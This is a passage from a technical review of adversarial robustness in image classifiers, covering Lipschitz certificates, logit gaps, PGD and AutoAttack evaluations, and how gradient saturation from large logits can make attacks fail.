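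Bunzel's figures come from networks whose robustness was measured with AutoAttack rather than certificates, so they don't measure how much enlarging a certified gap lowers clean accuracy. They do show that Lipschitz networks aren't the only ones that lose clean accuracy. The largest LipNeXt network reaches 92.7% on CIFAR-10, 3.3 points below the 96.0% that *VanillaBench* lists for WideResNet-28-10, a common ordinary network. That difference is close to the average drop from adversarial training at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, although the two networks differ in architecture, size and training data.

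## Why can maximising the gap lower accuracy under FGSM and PGD?

An image that a network misclassifies before any attack also counts as a failure under FGSM and PGD, so a loss of clean accuracy carries over to accuracy under attack. There are other possible explanations. The logits may change faster as the gap widens, so the input margin doesn't grow. Training may widen gaps that were already large while images near the decision boundary lose their gaps. The certificate may also cover ℓ2 changes while the attack makes ℓ∞ changes.

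An ideal experiment would change only the weight on the gap, keep L fixed, and measure clean accuracy, certified accuracy and accuracy under both attacks. Neither of the two closest experiments does all of this. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* compares several losses for 1-Lipschitz networks, but those comparisons include no attacks. Fazlyab and colleagues report clean, PGD and certified accuracy together, but they reward the certified radius instead of the gap, let L change during training, and don't test FGSM.

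### Increasing the reward

Fazlyab and colleagues' loss weights the certified radius by λ. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results as they changed only λ, with an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. The last column gives the share of correct predictions that PGD overturned.

| λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy | Overturned by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.19% | 73.45% | 0% | 11.7% |
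| 5 | 82.87% | 73.57% | 0% | 11.2% |
| 15 | 74.82% | 72.31% | 64.16% | 3.4% |
| 20 | 72.00% | 69.67% | 62.65% | 3.2% |
| 50 | 67.32% | 64.94% | 59.68% | 3.5% |

Accuracy under PGD stays almost level up to λ = 15 and then falls. Clean and certified accuracy fall with it, so there is no trade-off between resistance to attacks and certificates when the reward is very strong.

A weak reward seems to help a lot. An ordinary network of the same design was 87.5% accurate on clean images but only 32.5% accurate under PGD. With λ = 1, accuracy under PGD was more than twice as high, although no image had a certificate. Some of that difference may come from the attack, because the paper takes its figures for other methods from earlier publications, where PGD may have been run differently.

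The attack may also have been weak. It took 100 steps of size 0.001. If that size refers to the ℓ2 norm, the steps add up to at most 0.1, less than the budget of about 0.14, and a stronger attack could lower every figure in the PGD column.

### Images that are wrong before the attack

Errors on clean images explain almost all of the fall in accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10. Between λ = 15 and λ = 50, clean accuracy dropped by 7.5 points and accuracy under PGD by 7.4, while the share of correct predictions that PGD overturned barely changed.

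On Tiny-ImageNet, when λ rose from 100 to 130, certified accuracy rose from 0% to 17.8% but accuracy under PGD fell from 30.6% to 23.2%. Accuracy under PGD fell because the network classified fewer clean images correctly, not because it became easier to attack. Clean accuracy fell from 41.2% to 24.4%, while the share of correct predictions that PGD overturned fell from 26% to 5%.

When the network starts to misclassify a clean image, its accuracy under attack doesn't always fall, because PGD may already have been able to make it misclassify that image. When λ rose from 5 to 15 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by 8.1 points and accuracy under PGD by only 1.3. Most of the newly misclassified images were probably ones the network had classified correctly by a narrow margin.

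On MNIST, however, clean errors aren't the whole explanation. With the cap on the rewarded radius at 2.2, raising λ from 20 to 40 lowered accuracy under PGD from 88.46% to 86.76%, but clean accuracy only from 96.26% to 95.98%. The drop in clean accuracy can therefore account for at most 0.28 of the 1.70 points lost under PGD. The share of correct predictions that PGD overturned also rose from 8.1% to 9.6%. These are small differences between single runs, but they match the earlier MNIST results, in which a higher cap had the same effect.

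### When the slope grows with the gap

Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, derived a simple estimate of how large an FGSM-style change must be to alter a label. Let w be the gradient of the true class's lead over a rival class i, that is, w = ∇F_y − ∇F_i. If the logits are linear near the image, the most damaging ℓ∞ change of size ε moves every pixel value by ε against the sign of w. The lead then shrinks by ε · ‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in w. It reaches zero at

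ε = (F_y − F_i) / ‖∇F_y − ∇F_i‖₁.

The formula resembles the one for the certified radius, but it uses the slope at the image itself instead of a bound on the slope everywhere. The result is therefore an estimate rather than a guarantee.

Suppose one network has a gap of 10 and its slopes add up to 1,000. Its label changes at ε = 0.01, or about 2.6/255. A second network has a gap of only 2, but its slopes add up to 40, so its label doesn't change until ε is five times as large, at 0.05, or about 12.8/255.

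On MNIST, Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training made the gaps smaller but shrank the slopes far more, so the ratio of gap to slope rose. They attribute the smaller gaps to the cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Attacked images are harder to classify, so the network can lower its loss by being less confident.

A simplified two-class case shows how strong this incentive is. Suppose the network gives every attacked image a gap of the same size, whether it favours the right class or the wrong one. If the network gets 99% of the images right, the average cross-entropy is lowest when the gap is ln(99/1), or about 4.6. If it gets 60% right, the best gap is ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

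Shafahi and colleagues checked their estimate by comparing the share of images for which ε exceeded the budget with accuracy under attacks that used two different losses.

| Network and ℓ∞ budget | Predicted accuracy | Attack on cross-entropy | Attack on logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary, 0.3 | 0.0% | 7.1% | 0.2% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained, 0.3 | 56.7% | 95.3% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary, 8/255 | 0.0% | 13.3% | 10.6% |
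| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained, 8/255 | 55.0% | 56.2% | 55.6% |

The estimate works well for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network but is much too low for the MNIST one, probably because the slope can change a lot within a budget of 0.3. The attacks in this table were probably single-step, since the paper gives a lower figure of about 47% for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 under iterative attacks.

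*Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues, 2021) also found smaller gaps in adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10. The study trained ResNet-18 networks from three random seeds and attacked them with the two versions of PGD from AutoAttack. The ordinary networks averaged 94.5% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack, while the adversarially trained ones averaged 74.0% and 41.5%. In the adversarially trained networks, many gaps were close to zero and few exceeded 5. The difference depends partly on when training stops. Late in adversarial training, the largest logits on the training images grew considerably, while the networks remained highly robust.

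### Does a smaller gap cause the resistance?

Shafahi and colleagues tested whether shrinking the gaps directly could make a network resistant without using attacks during training. They used label smoothing, which trains the network towards less certain labels. With ten classes and a smoothing strength of 0.75, the target probability is 32.5% for the true class and 7.5% for each of the others. The loss is then lowest at a gap of ln(32.5/7.5), or about 1.47, whereas without smoothing it keeps falling as the gap grows. On MNIST, label smoothing alone made the network slightly less resistant. The slopes shrank, but the gaps shrank so much that they cancelled the benefit.

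They also tried logit squeezing, which adds a penalty on the size of the logits. With a strong penalty, an MNIST network had 64.1% clean accuracy and 0% under a 40-step PGD attack. When they kept the same penalty and added random noise to the training images, the figures were 97.2% and 76.1%. With noise, logit squeezing actually widened the gaps while reducing the slopes. A resistant network can therefore have smaller gaps than an ordinary one or larger ones. (Some of the resistance from such penalties may also be an illusion, because they can mislead gradient-based attacks.)

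Seguin and colleagues trained a new network to copy an adversarially trained network's logits on unmodified images, and it gained much of that network's resistance to attack without training on attacked images. Slightly changing the copied logits could weaken or remove this resistance, even when the largest logits stayed the same. The average gap is therefore a poor summary of what a network learns from adversarial training.

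Steeper slopes can't fully explain the MNIST results of Fazlyab and colleagues, though, because their loss rewards the certified radius rather than the raw gap. An image whose certified radius exceeds the attack budget is safe however steep the logits are, so any extra successful PGD attacks must be on other images.

### Gaps that grow on the wrong images

Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network with two classes classifies ten images correctly, each with a certified radius of 0.8 and an input margin of 1.2. At a budget of 1, certified accuracy is 0%, but no attack can succeed. Further training raises the certified radius of five images to 1.1, but lowers the radius of the other five to 0.4 and their input margin to 0.7. Certified accuracy is now 50% and clean accuracy is still 100%, but a perfect attack lowers accuracy to 50%.

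Maximising the gap can lower accuracy under attack whenever widening it for some images narrows it for others. In the earlier four-point example, a temperature of 1 shrank the inner points' gaps without causing clean errors, so an attack with a budget of 0.4 could cause 40% of the data to be misclassified. At a temperature of 2, the same points were misclassified even without an attack. A shrinking gap can therefore first make an image vulnerable to attack and then cause a clean error. MNIST may show mainly the first stage and CIFAR-10 the second.

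Fazlyab and colleagues' tests of the cap fit this account. On CIFAR-10, raising the cap from 0.2 to 0.5 rewarded radii far beyond the budget of about 0.14, and the certified radii tended to grow. But certified accuracy at the budget fell from 64.2% to 61.0%, and clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD also fell. The network gained radius beyond the budget, which does not count towards certified accuracy at that budget, and lost correct predictions on other inputs.

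A higher cap can still help up to a point, as it did for certified accuracy on MNIST. Radii are often smaller on new images than on training images, so training for radii somewhat larger than the budget can help more test images reach it.

Lai and colleagues replaced certificate regularization, which keeps rewarding a larger gap however large it already is, with logit annealing, whose reward fades as the gap grows. They tested three types of 1-Lipschitz layer on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Certified accuracy at 36/255 rose in all six comparisons, by 0.3 to 1.1 points, and clean accuracy rose in five. This suggests that the constant reward was enlarging the gap needlessly on easy images, although the improvements are small and the two losses also differ in other ways. The comparison didn't include attack results, so it doesn't show whether the fading reward would also help under PGD.

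The most direct test would compare each image's results across the networks. If this explanation is right, the images that PGD newly causes to be misclassified should have smaller input margins than before, while other images gained certificates. Fazlyab and colleagues report only totals and the overall distribution of radii, which fit the explanation but don't prove it.

### An ℓ2 certificate and an ℓ∞ attack

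The largest apparent conflict between certificates and attacks comes from comparing different norms. Lai and colleagues tested BRONet-L, which they designed for ℓ2 certificates, with an ℓ∞ version of AutoAttack. They listed it beside networks that other researchers had trained for ℓ∞ certificates, using methods such as IBP and SABR.

| Network | Clean | Under attack, ℓ∞ 2/255 | Under attack, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Certified |
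|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet-L | 81.6% | 68.8% | 21.0% | 70.6% at ℓ2 36/255 |
| SABR for 2/255 | 79.5% | 65.8% | – | 62.6% at ℓ∞ 2/255 |
| SABR for 8/255 | 52.0% | – | 35.7% | 35.3% at ℓ∞ 8/255 |
| IBP for 8/255 | 48.9% | – | 35.4% | 35.3% at ℓ∞ 8/255 |

BRONet-L's 70.6% and 21.0% concern very different sets of changes. BRONet-L does well at the smaller ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, slightly better than SABR. A change within that budget can have an ℓ2 size of up to about 111/255, and BRONet-L certifies 42.5% of images at an ℓ2 size of 108/255. So a proof covers the whole ℓ∞ budget for slightly fewer than 42.5% of images, while 68.8% survive the attack.

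The conflict disappears when the attack and the certificate use the same norm. Lai and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a smaller network, BRONet-M, at the same budgets as its certificates. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.1%.

| Budget | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% |
| 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% |
| 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% |

A difference in norms can also create a real trade-off. Suppose the lead of one class over another is linear in the input, with gradient w. The ℓ2 distance to the boundary is the lead divided by ‖w‖₂, but the ℓ∞ distance is the lead divided by ‖w‖₁. If ‖w‖₂ = 1, then ‖w‖₁ is 10 when w spreads evenly over 100 pixel values and 30 when it spreads evenly over 900. If a network moves from the first gradient to the second while its lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3, its ℓ2 margin also grows from 0.2 to 0.3, but its ℓ∞ margin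 falls from 0.02 to 0.01.

Training for ℓ2 certificates could thus lower accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack even if the network became more robust to ℓ2 perturbations on every image. BRONet-L's results don't show whether this happens, because they come from one network rather than several trained with increasing weight on the gap.

A difference in norms can't explain the results of Fazlyab and colleagues either. Their MNIST budget of 1.58 is larger than the range of a pixel value, so an ℓ∞ attack of that size could replace any digit with any other. Accuracy under PGD stayed near 87%, which would be impossible against such an attack, so the attack must have used the ℓ2 norm, like the certificate.

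### Certified training and adversarial training

IBP and SABR are based on convex relaxation, which encloses all the network's possible outputs for the allowed images in a simpler, larger region. IBP, short for interval bound propagation, finds this region by calculating a lower and an upper limit for every neuron. The smallest signed gap in the region is a guaranteed lower bound on the gap for any allowed image, and training aims to raise it. SABR applies the same calculation to a small part of the set of allowed images, which it chooses with an attack.

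At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, both methods are less accurate under attack than adversarial training. They reach 35% to 36%, compared with about 47% for the adversarially trained network that Shafahi and colleagues used as a reference and 74% for the best network by Bartoldson and colleagues, mentioned earlier. The networks differ in size and training data, but much of the shortfall comes from lower clean accuracy. SABR's network classifies only 52.0% of unmodified images correctly, and its accuracy under attack cannot be higher than that.

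Clean accuracy is low partly because the enclosing region contains outputs that no allowed image produces. Training penalises the network for these outputs anyway, much as it does with a loose Lipschitz bound.

Resistance to attack also depends on how these methods are tuned. Researchers usually tune them for certified accuracy, but *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) tuned one for accuracy under attack. The tuned method prevented a failure in which networks trained on single-step attacks suddenly lose their resistance to multi-step ones, and in some settings it matched adversarial training with multi-step attacks. So convex relaxation doesn't always make a network less resistant than adversarial training does.

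### Results in which certificates and resistance improve together

Tsuzuku and colleagues' experiments on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, are evidence against a general trade-off. Lipschitz-margin training lowered clean accuracy from 98.31% to 96.38%. But it raised accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change to the image that lifts another class's logit above the true class's. For changes of size 0.5, accuracy rose from 20.98% to 55.11%. The attack overturned 43% of the Lipschitz-margin network's correct predictions, compared with 79% of the ordinary network's.

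This comparison is with an ordinary network, so it agrees with the first part of the pattern on CIFAR-10, where a weak reward for the certified radius came with much higher accuracy under PGD. It gives little evidence about the effect of strengthening an already strong reward.

Better methods can also raise both measures at once. On MNIST, with a budget of 1.58, Fazlyab and colleagues compare their best network with earlier ones of the same design.

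| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo | 92.9% | 68.9% | 50.1% |
| Huang and colleagues' local bounds | 96.3% | 78.2% | 55.8% |
| Fazlyab and colleagues | 96.3% | 88.0% | 63.4% |

On CIFAR-10, their network had lower clean accuracy than the best version of Huang and colleagues' method (74.8% vs. 77.4%) but higher accuracy under PGD (72.3% vs. 70.4%), so lower clean accuracy doesn't always mean lower accuracy under attack. On Tiny-ImageNet, however, their network was worse on all three measures. The earlier networks may have been tested with a different version of PGD, so small differences in PGD accuracy mean little.

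*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) concludes that resistance to attacks inevitably shrinks as the certified radius grows. It draws this conclusion from plots of its method, HyCAS, which combines Lipschitz-constrained layers with random noise inside the network. The plots show certified accuracy at increasing ℓ2 radii and accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of increasing strength, and the curves slope downwards.

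The curves don't support that conclusion. They mainly show that the same network does worse on harder tests, as any classifier would. On CIFAR-10, for instance, the same HyCAS network's certified accuracy falls from 70.1% at a radius of 0.25 to 22.9% at 1.5. Showing a trade-off between certificates and resistance would require comparing different networks at a fixed radius and a fixed attack budget.

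The plot does include one change to the network itself, which shows a trade-off between clean accuracy and certificates at large radii. Raising the standard deviation of the noise from 0.25 to 0.50 increased certified accuracy at a radius of 2 from 8.5% to 12.5%, but reduced clean accuracy from 85.4% to 80.7%.

Dhar and colleagues also compared different networks under fixed conditions. They started with ordinary randomized smoothing, added HyCAS's four components one at a time, and tested each version on CIFAR-10.

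| Version | Certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 0.75 | Accuracy under PGD at ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 32.4% | 57.5% |
| With one component | 36.9% | 61.2% |
| With two components | 40.2% | 64.8% |
| With three components | 42.3% | 66.7% |
| With all four | 44.3% | 70.1% |

Both measures rise at every step, contrary to the claimed trade-off. But the steps change the architecture rather than the weight on the gap, so they don't isolate the effect of maximising the gap.

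The proof behind the certificates also has an error. The paper shows that each HyCAS block has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2 and then states that a stack of blocks does too. But the constants multiply, so two blocks can have a constant of 4 and ten can have one of 1,024. The paper's radius, the gap divided by 4, is therefore not a proven certificate for a network with several blocks. The error doesn't affect the PGD results, but the certified figures can't confirm that both kinds of robustness improved.

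## When does a large gap make an attack fail for the wrong reason?

FGSM and PGD usually take their direction from the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, and this gradient shrinks as the gap grows. If the gap is large enough, the computer rounds the gradient to zero and the attack stops, even when an adversarial input lies close by. This rounding makes accuracy under attack high even if the network isn't robust.

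### How large logits stop the attack

With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + exp(−g)), where g is the signed gap. Its gradient with respect to the image is

∇ₓℓ = −∇ₓg / (1 + exp(g)).

The attack needs only ∇ₓg, which gives the direction in which the gap g changes fastest. Cross-entropy multiplies this gradient by 1/(1 + exp(g)), which falls almost exponentially as g grows.

| Logits multiplied by | Gap | Factor in exact arithmetic | Factor in 32-bit arithmetic |
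|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 14 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100 | 140 | 2 × 10⁻⁶¹ | 0 |

The last entry is zero because the usual 32-bit format can't represent positive numbers smaller than about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. Multiplying the logits by 100 also makes ∇ₓg 100 times as large, but the product is still zero because the other factor is zero.

FGSM and the ℓ∞ version of PGD use only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so multiplying the gradient by a small positive factor such as 8 × 10⁻⁷ doesn't affect them. As Croce and Hein explain, the problem arises when an entry becomes exactly zero, because its sign is then zero too. If every entry is zero, FGSM returns the original image. PGD stays at its starting point however many steps it takes, because each step computes the same zero gradient.

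Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, attribute misleading gradients to ordinary rounding as well as exact zeros. Rounding can mislead an attack by removing only part of the gradient, for example. The gradient contains the term (p_y − 1) · ∇F_y, which lowers the true class's logit, and a term pᵢ · ∇Fᵢ for each rival class i, which raises that rival's logit. 32-bit arithmetic typically rounds p_y to exactly 1 when the gap exceeds about 17. The first term then becomes zero, while the rival's probability, about 4 × 10⁻⁸, remains nonzero.

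Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the true class's logit by 3 and the rival's by 1. The attack should darken the pixel, because brightening it widens the gap by 2. But if rounding removes the true class's term from the gradient, the attack brightens the pixel instead. So very small gradients can still be a problem if rounding changes some of their signs.

### One network at four scales

Croce and Hein demonstrated the problem on a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues had published in 2019. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and attacked each version with 100 steps of PGD, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. With the original logits, almost every entry in the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a suitable constant was enough to make the attack work.

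Rescaling doesn't affect a network's decisions or its certified radius, so the adversarial inputs were the same images at all four scales, and the true robust accuracy stayed the same. Rescaling affected only PGD's ability to find those inputs.

In Croce and Hein's full evaluation, the network's clean accuracy was 81.30%. Its accuracy was still 79.67% under their self-tuning PGD with cross-entropy, but only 40.22% under AutoAttack. The 79.67% was therefore a valid but very loose upper bound on robust accuracy. Atzmon and colleagues had not been misled, since they had reported 43.17%.

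Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same network with their own version of PGD and got nearly the same result. Accuracy under attack was 79.12% with ordinary cross-entropy and 40.12% when they rescaled the logits at every step. They also tested 29 other networks, most of them adversarially trained, and rescaling changed each one's accuracy under attack by less than four percentage points. Extreme saturation therefore seems to be rare among well-known defences. Yu and colleagues attribute these smaller changes to floating-point errors too, but rescaling also changes how much weight the loss gives to each rival class, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

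Attacks can also fail this way against ordinary classifiers. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot, and ran PGD on 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles. For a ResNet-20, the gradient at the first step was exactly zero on all 1,000 images. A smaller convolutional network had a zero gradient on all 500 filled bubbles but on none of the empty ones. On the empty ones, it gave the wrong class an average probability of about 10⁻²¹, which was still large enough for the gradient to have a usable sign.

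Both networks were at least 99.98% accurate on new images of bubbles. Cross-entropy training can readily push the logits up on such an easy task. Mahmood and colleagues also found that their convolutional networks kept some accuracy even when the attack could change the image without limit. Such an attack could replace the whole image, so any remaining accuracy must mean that its search failed.

### Attacks that don't depend on the scale

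The simplest remedy is to rescale the logits before computing the loss. A single scaling constant may work for some images but not others, so Yu and colleagues multiply the logits by t/g at each step, where g is the current gap. They hold this multiplier fixed when taking the gradient. The loss is then computed with a gap of t, whatever the original gap was.

Their choice of t maximises the useful part of the gradient. With two classes, this means maximising t/(1 + exp(t)), which gives t ≈ 1.28. An earlier version of the method used t = 1, where the expression is only about 3% below its maximum. This may be why the new version improves so little on the old one, which had already brought Atzmon and colleagues' network down to 40.15%.

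Another option is to drop the exponentials. The Carlini–Wagner loss is just −g, the largest rival logit minus the true class's logit, so its gradient doesn't fade as the gap grows. Used in PGD, it gave 40.07% on the same network. Its value still depends on the scale, however, and Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could in principle hide its gradient too. They therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

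DLR = −(F_y − largest rival logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit).

For the logits 5.0, 3.6 and 1.0, with the first class as the true one, the loss is −1.4/4.0 = −0.35. Multiplying all three logits by ten leaves the loss unchanged, since −14/40 is also −0.35. The loss is positive only when the prediction is wrong. It needs at least three classes, so Mahmood and colleagues had to modify it for their two-class ballot data.

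Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, remove the scale in a different way, by replacing each logit with the cosine of the angle between the network's last features and the weights for that class. The cosine always lies between −1 and 1, and multiplying the weights by a positive constant doesn't change it. But the class with the largest cosine may not have the largest logit, because the logits also depend on the length of each class's weights and on added constants. An attack that uses the cosines is therefore partly aimed at a different classifier, and one has to check its results on the original classifier.

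Minimum-distance attacks look for the smallest change to the input that alters the label, rather than raising a loss within a fixed budget. FAB, the minimum-distance attack in AutoAttack, treats the boundary between two classes as locally flat and uses the gradients of the logits to move towards it. It estimates the distance to the boundary as the gap between the two logits divided by the gap's slope, so rescaling the logits doesn't change the estimate.

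None of these methods works on every network. Croce and Hein compared each attack in AutoAttack with the best single attack on each network and recorded its largest shortfall in percentage points of accuracy.

| Attack | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|
| Self-tuning PGD with cross-entropy | 89 |
| Square Attack, a random search without gradients | 70 |
| FAB | 59 |
| Self-tuning PGD with DLR | 12 |

The first figure comes from a network with 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 0% under the DLR attack. FAB did worst on a network whose output jumps abruptly as the image changes, so its gradients are little help in finding adversarial inputs. FAB found none for that network, while Square Attack cut its accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. AutoAttack counts an image as misclassified if any of its four attacks succeeds, so one attack can make up for another's failure.

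PGD has other weaknesses that remain after the effect of scale is removed. Yu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network trained with MMA, a method designed to maximise the distance to the decision boundary. Under PGD, the network's accuracy was 47.69% with cross-entropy and 47.05% with their rescaled loss, but AutoAttack lowered it to 39.76%.

### When the gaps are too small

Cross-entropy can also misdirect an attack when the logits are close together. Suppose the true class has a logit of 0.3, the runner-up 0.2 and eight other classes 0. The attack should help the runner-up overtake the true class. But softmax gives the runner-up only 13% of the nine rivals' combined probability, so most of the weight in the gradient goes to the eight classes that are further behind. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises the runner-up's share to 48%, and multiplying them by 100 raises it to almost 100%. Unlike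 in the two-class case, rescaling changes the direction of the gradient even in exact arithmetic.

This probably explains a result in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj, Masi and colleagues, 2021). The paper evaluates GAIRAT, a form of adversarial training that gives more weight to images that PGD can make the network misclassify in a few steps. Hitaj and colleagues multiplied the logits by 10 during the attack, whereas Croce and Hein had divided them.

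| Training method | Accuracy under ordinary PGD | With logits multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79% | 68.63% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% |

The middle column comes from earlier papers and the last from Hitaj and colleagues' own tests, so small differences between them mean little. But GAIRAT's lead over ordinary adversarial training turned into a deficit of almost nine points. Running ordinary PGD for more steps wouldn't have revealed this, because GAIRAT's accuracy barely changed even at 200 steps. For the other two methods, multiplying the logits made the attack weaker, so one has to try several scales and count an image as misclassified if the attack succeeds at any of them.

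### How a better network can do worse under PGD

GAIRAT belongs to a group of methods that try to improve adversarial training by concentrating on the images closest to the decision boundary. Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, investigated why these methods often do well under PGD and badly under AutoAttack. They compared ordinary adversarial training with GAIRAT and four related methods:

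- MAIL gives more weight to an image when the true class's probability is only slightly above the largest other one, or below it.
- MART puts more emphasis on images that the network misclassifies or is unsure about.
- MMA adapts the size of the attack to each training image.
- EWAT gives more weight to images for which the network spreads its probability over many classes.

They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 three times with each method and tested it at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The table also includes SOVR, a new method they designed after studying the others. The first column gives the average signed gap on attacked training images at the end of training. The accuracies are for test images, measured at the point in training when each network did best under PGD.

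| Method | Average signed gap | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 3.66 | 81.6% | 57.6% | 52.5% | 48.0% |
| MART | 3.46 | 78.3% | 58.0% | 54.0% | 46.9% |
| MMA | −0.56 | 85.5% | 65.5% | 51.6% | 37.2% |
| GAIRAT | 0.26 | 78.7% | 63.1% | 62.0% | 37.7% |
| MAIL | 0.03 | 79.5% | 57.8% | 55.0% | 39.6% |
| EWAT | 2.25 | 82.8% | 57.7% | 52.3% | 48.2% |
| SOVR | 4.34 | 81.9% | 57.0% | 50.9% | 49.4% |

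GAIRAT has the highest accuracy under PGD but the second lowest under AutoAttack, while SOVR has the lowest under PGD and the highest under AutoAttack. Changing only the loss in PGD from cross-entropy to Carlini–Wagner lowered GAIRAT's accuracy from 62.0% to 40.0%, which accounts for most of the difference between its results on the two tests.

Kanai and colleagues plotted the signed gaps of all the attacked training images. With ordinary adversarial training, the gaps formed two groups, large for easy images and near zero for difficult ones. With the reweighting methods, most gaps clustered near zero. These methods had narrowed the gaps of the easy images, which received less weight, and so made those images easier to attack. They hadn't widened the gaps of the difficult images.

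The small gaps alone don't explain why PGD failed. Kanai and colleagues point to the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which was smallest for GAIRAT and MAIL, although some of their logits changed quickly with the image. A small gradient alone doesn't stop a sign-based attack, but combined with fast-changing logits it suggests that the terms for different classes were largely cancelling, as can happen when softmax spreads probability over many competing classes. Another sign that the gradient was misleading is that SPSA, an attack that estimates slopes from the network's outputs, lowered GAIRAT's accuracy to 47.4%. Against ordinary adversarial training, SPSA was weaker than PGD, leaving accuracy at 56.8% compared with 52.5%.

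Extra weight does little to widen a gap. Kanai and colleagues studied a simplified problem in which training changes the logits of one image directly. After a long time t, cross-entropy with weight w and K classes produces a gap of about log(K · w · t). Multiplying the weight by five therefore adds only log 5, or about 1.6, to the gap. They proposed a different loss for the difficult images, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

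ℓ = log(1 + exp(−F_y)) + Σ log(1 + exp(Fᵢ)), where the sum covers every class i except y.

In the simplified problem, this loss eventually produces a gap about twice as large as cross-entropy does. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the ratio was 1.87. SOVR uses the new loss only for the images with the smallest gaps in each training batch (40% of them in the CIFAR-10 experiment) and keeps cross-entropy for the rest. The gradients of its logits were about the same size as with ordinary adversarial training, so SOVR did not widen the gaps just by scaling up the logits.

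As Kanai and colleagues applied the new loss to a larger share of each batch, the average gap on the training images kept growing, but accuracy under AutoAttack was highest when the share was 40%. Above that share, the network's robustness carried over less well to new images.

Compared with ordinary adversarial training, SOVR lowered accuracy under PGD by 1.6 points and raised it under AutoAttack by 1.4. Accuracy under PGD can therefore fall while robustness to the strongest attack tested rises. AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, but SOVR also had the highest accuracy under SPSA, at 57.7%. On a larger network and on CIFAR-100, SOVR again did slightly worse under PGD and better under AutoAttack. On SVHN, the two methods had almost the same accuracy under PGD (50.6% and 50.7%), but SOVR raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.6% to 48.5%.

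The reweighting methods have exceptions too. EWAT matched ordinary adversarial training under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and both EWAT and MART beat it on SVHN.

### Later evidence

*Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) reports a similar reversal. The ConjMask training method made networks highly resistant to standard gradient attacks, but their accuracy was close to zero under self-tuning PGD with DLR. Adding a logit-spread penalty and a term that encourages consistent outputs greatly improved accuracy under the DLR attack. These additions also lowered accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy, and the lower figure was again more realistic.

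*Geometry Is Not Robustness* warns against judging an attack by how smoothly its loss rises. On Fashion-MNIST, the average loss curves under PGD looked very similar for adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracies. The number of steps before each image was misclassified distinguished the networks better.

*Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) measures how far an attack lowers the gap, then divides both the gap and the drop by the largest drop that the slope at the original image predicts. Suppose the gap is 1.4, the predicted drop is 2.0 and PGD achieves a drop of 1.2. The rescaled gap is 0.7 and the rescaled drop is 0.6, so the image survives. Multiplying the logits by ten changes neither rescaled number, so networks whose logits have very different sizes can be compared. The extra drop that PGD achieves over a single step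 also helped identify networks whose accuracy would collapse when the attack ran longer.

### Could this explain the fall under PGD?

Saturation is unlikely in a 1-Lipschitz network. Its gap is at most √2 times the input margin, so a gap of 17 would require a margin of at least 12, about seven times the largest ℓ2 change that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows. Small gaps spread over many classes are a more likely problem, and rescaling the logits during the attack can help.

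Fazlyab and colleagues' networks had no such limit. For their MNIST network, the bounds on how fast one class's lead over another could change averaged 64. At that rate, a certified radius of 0.5 requires a lead of 32, well above the level at which rounding can remove part of the cross-entropy gradient. If their PGD attack used cross-entropy, it may have missed adversarial inputs.

An attack that misses adversarial inputs makes accuracy look too high. If saturation worsened as the gaps grew, it would therefore have hidden part of the fall in accuracy under PGD. Saturation could have caused the fall only if the attack failed more often on the networks with the weaker reward. Running AutoAttack on the same networks, at the same ℓ2 budget, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

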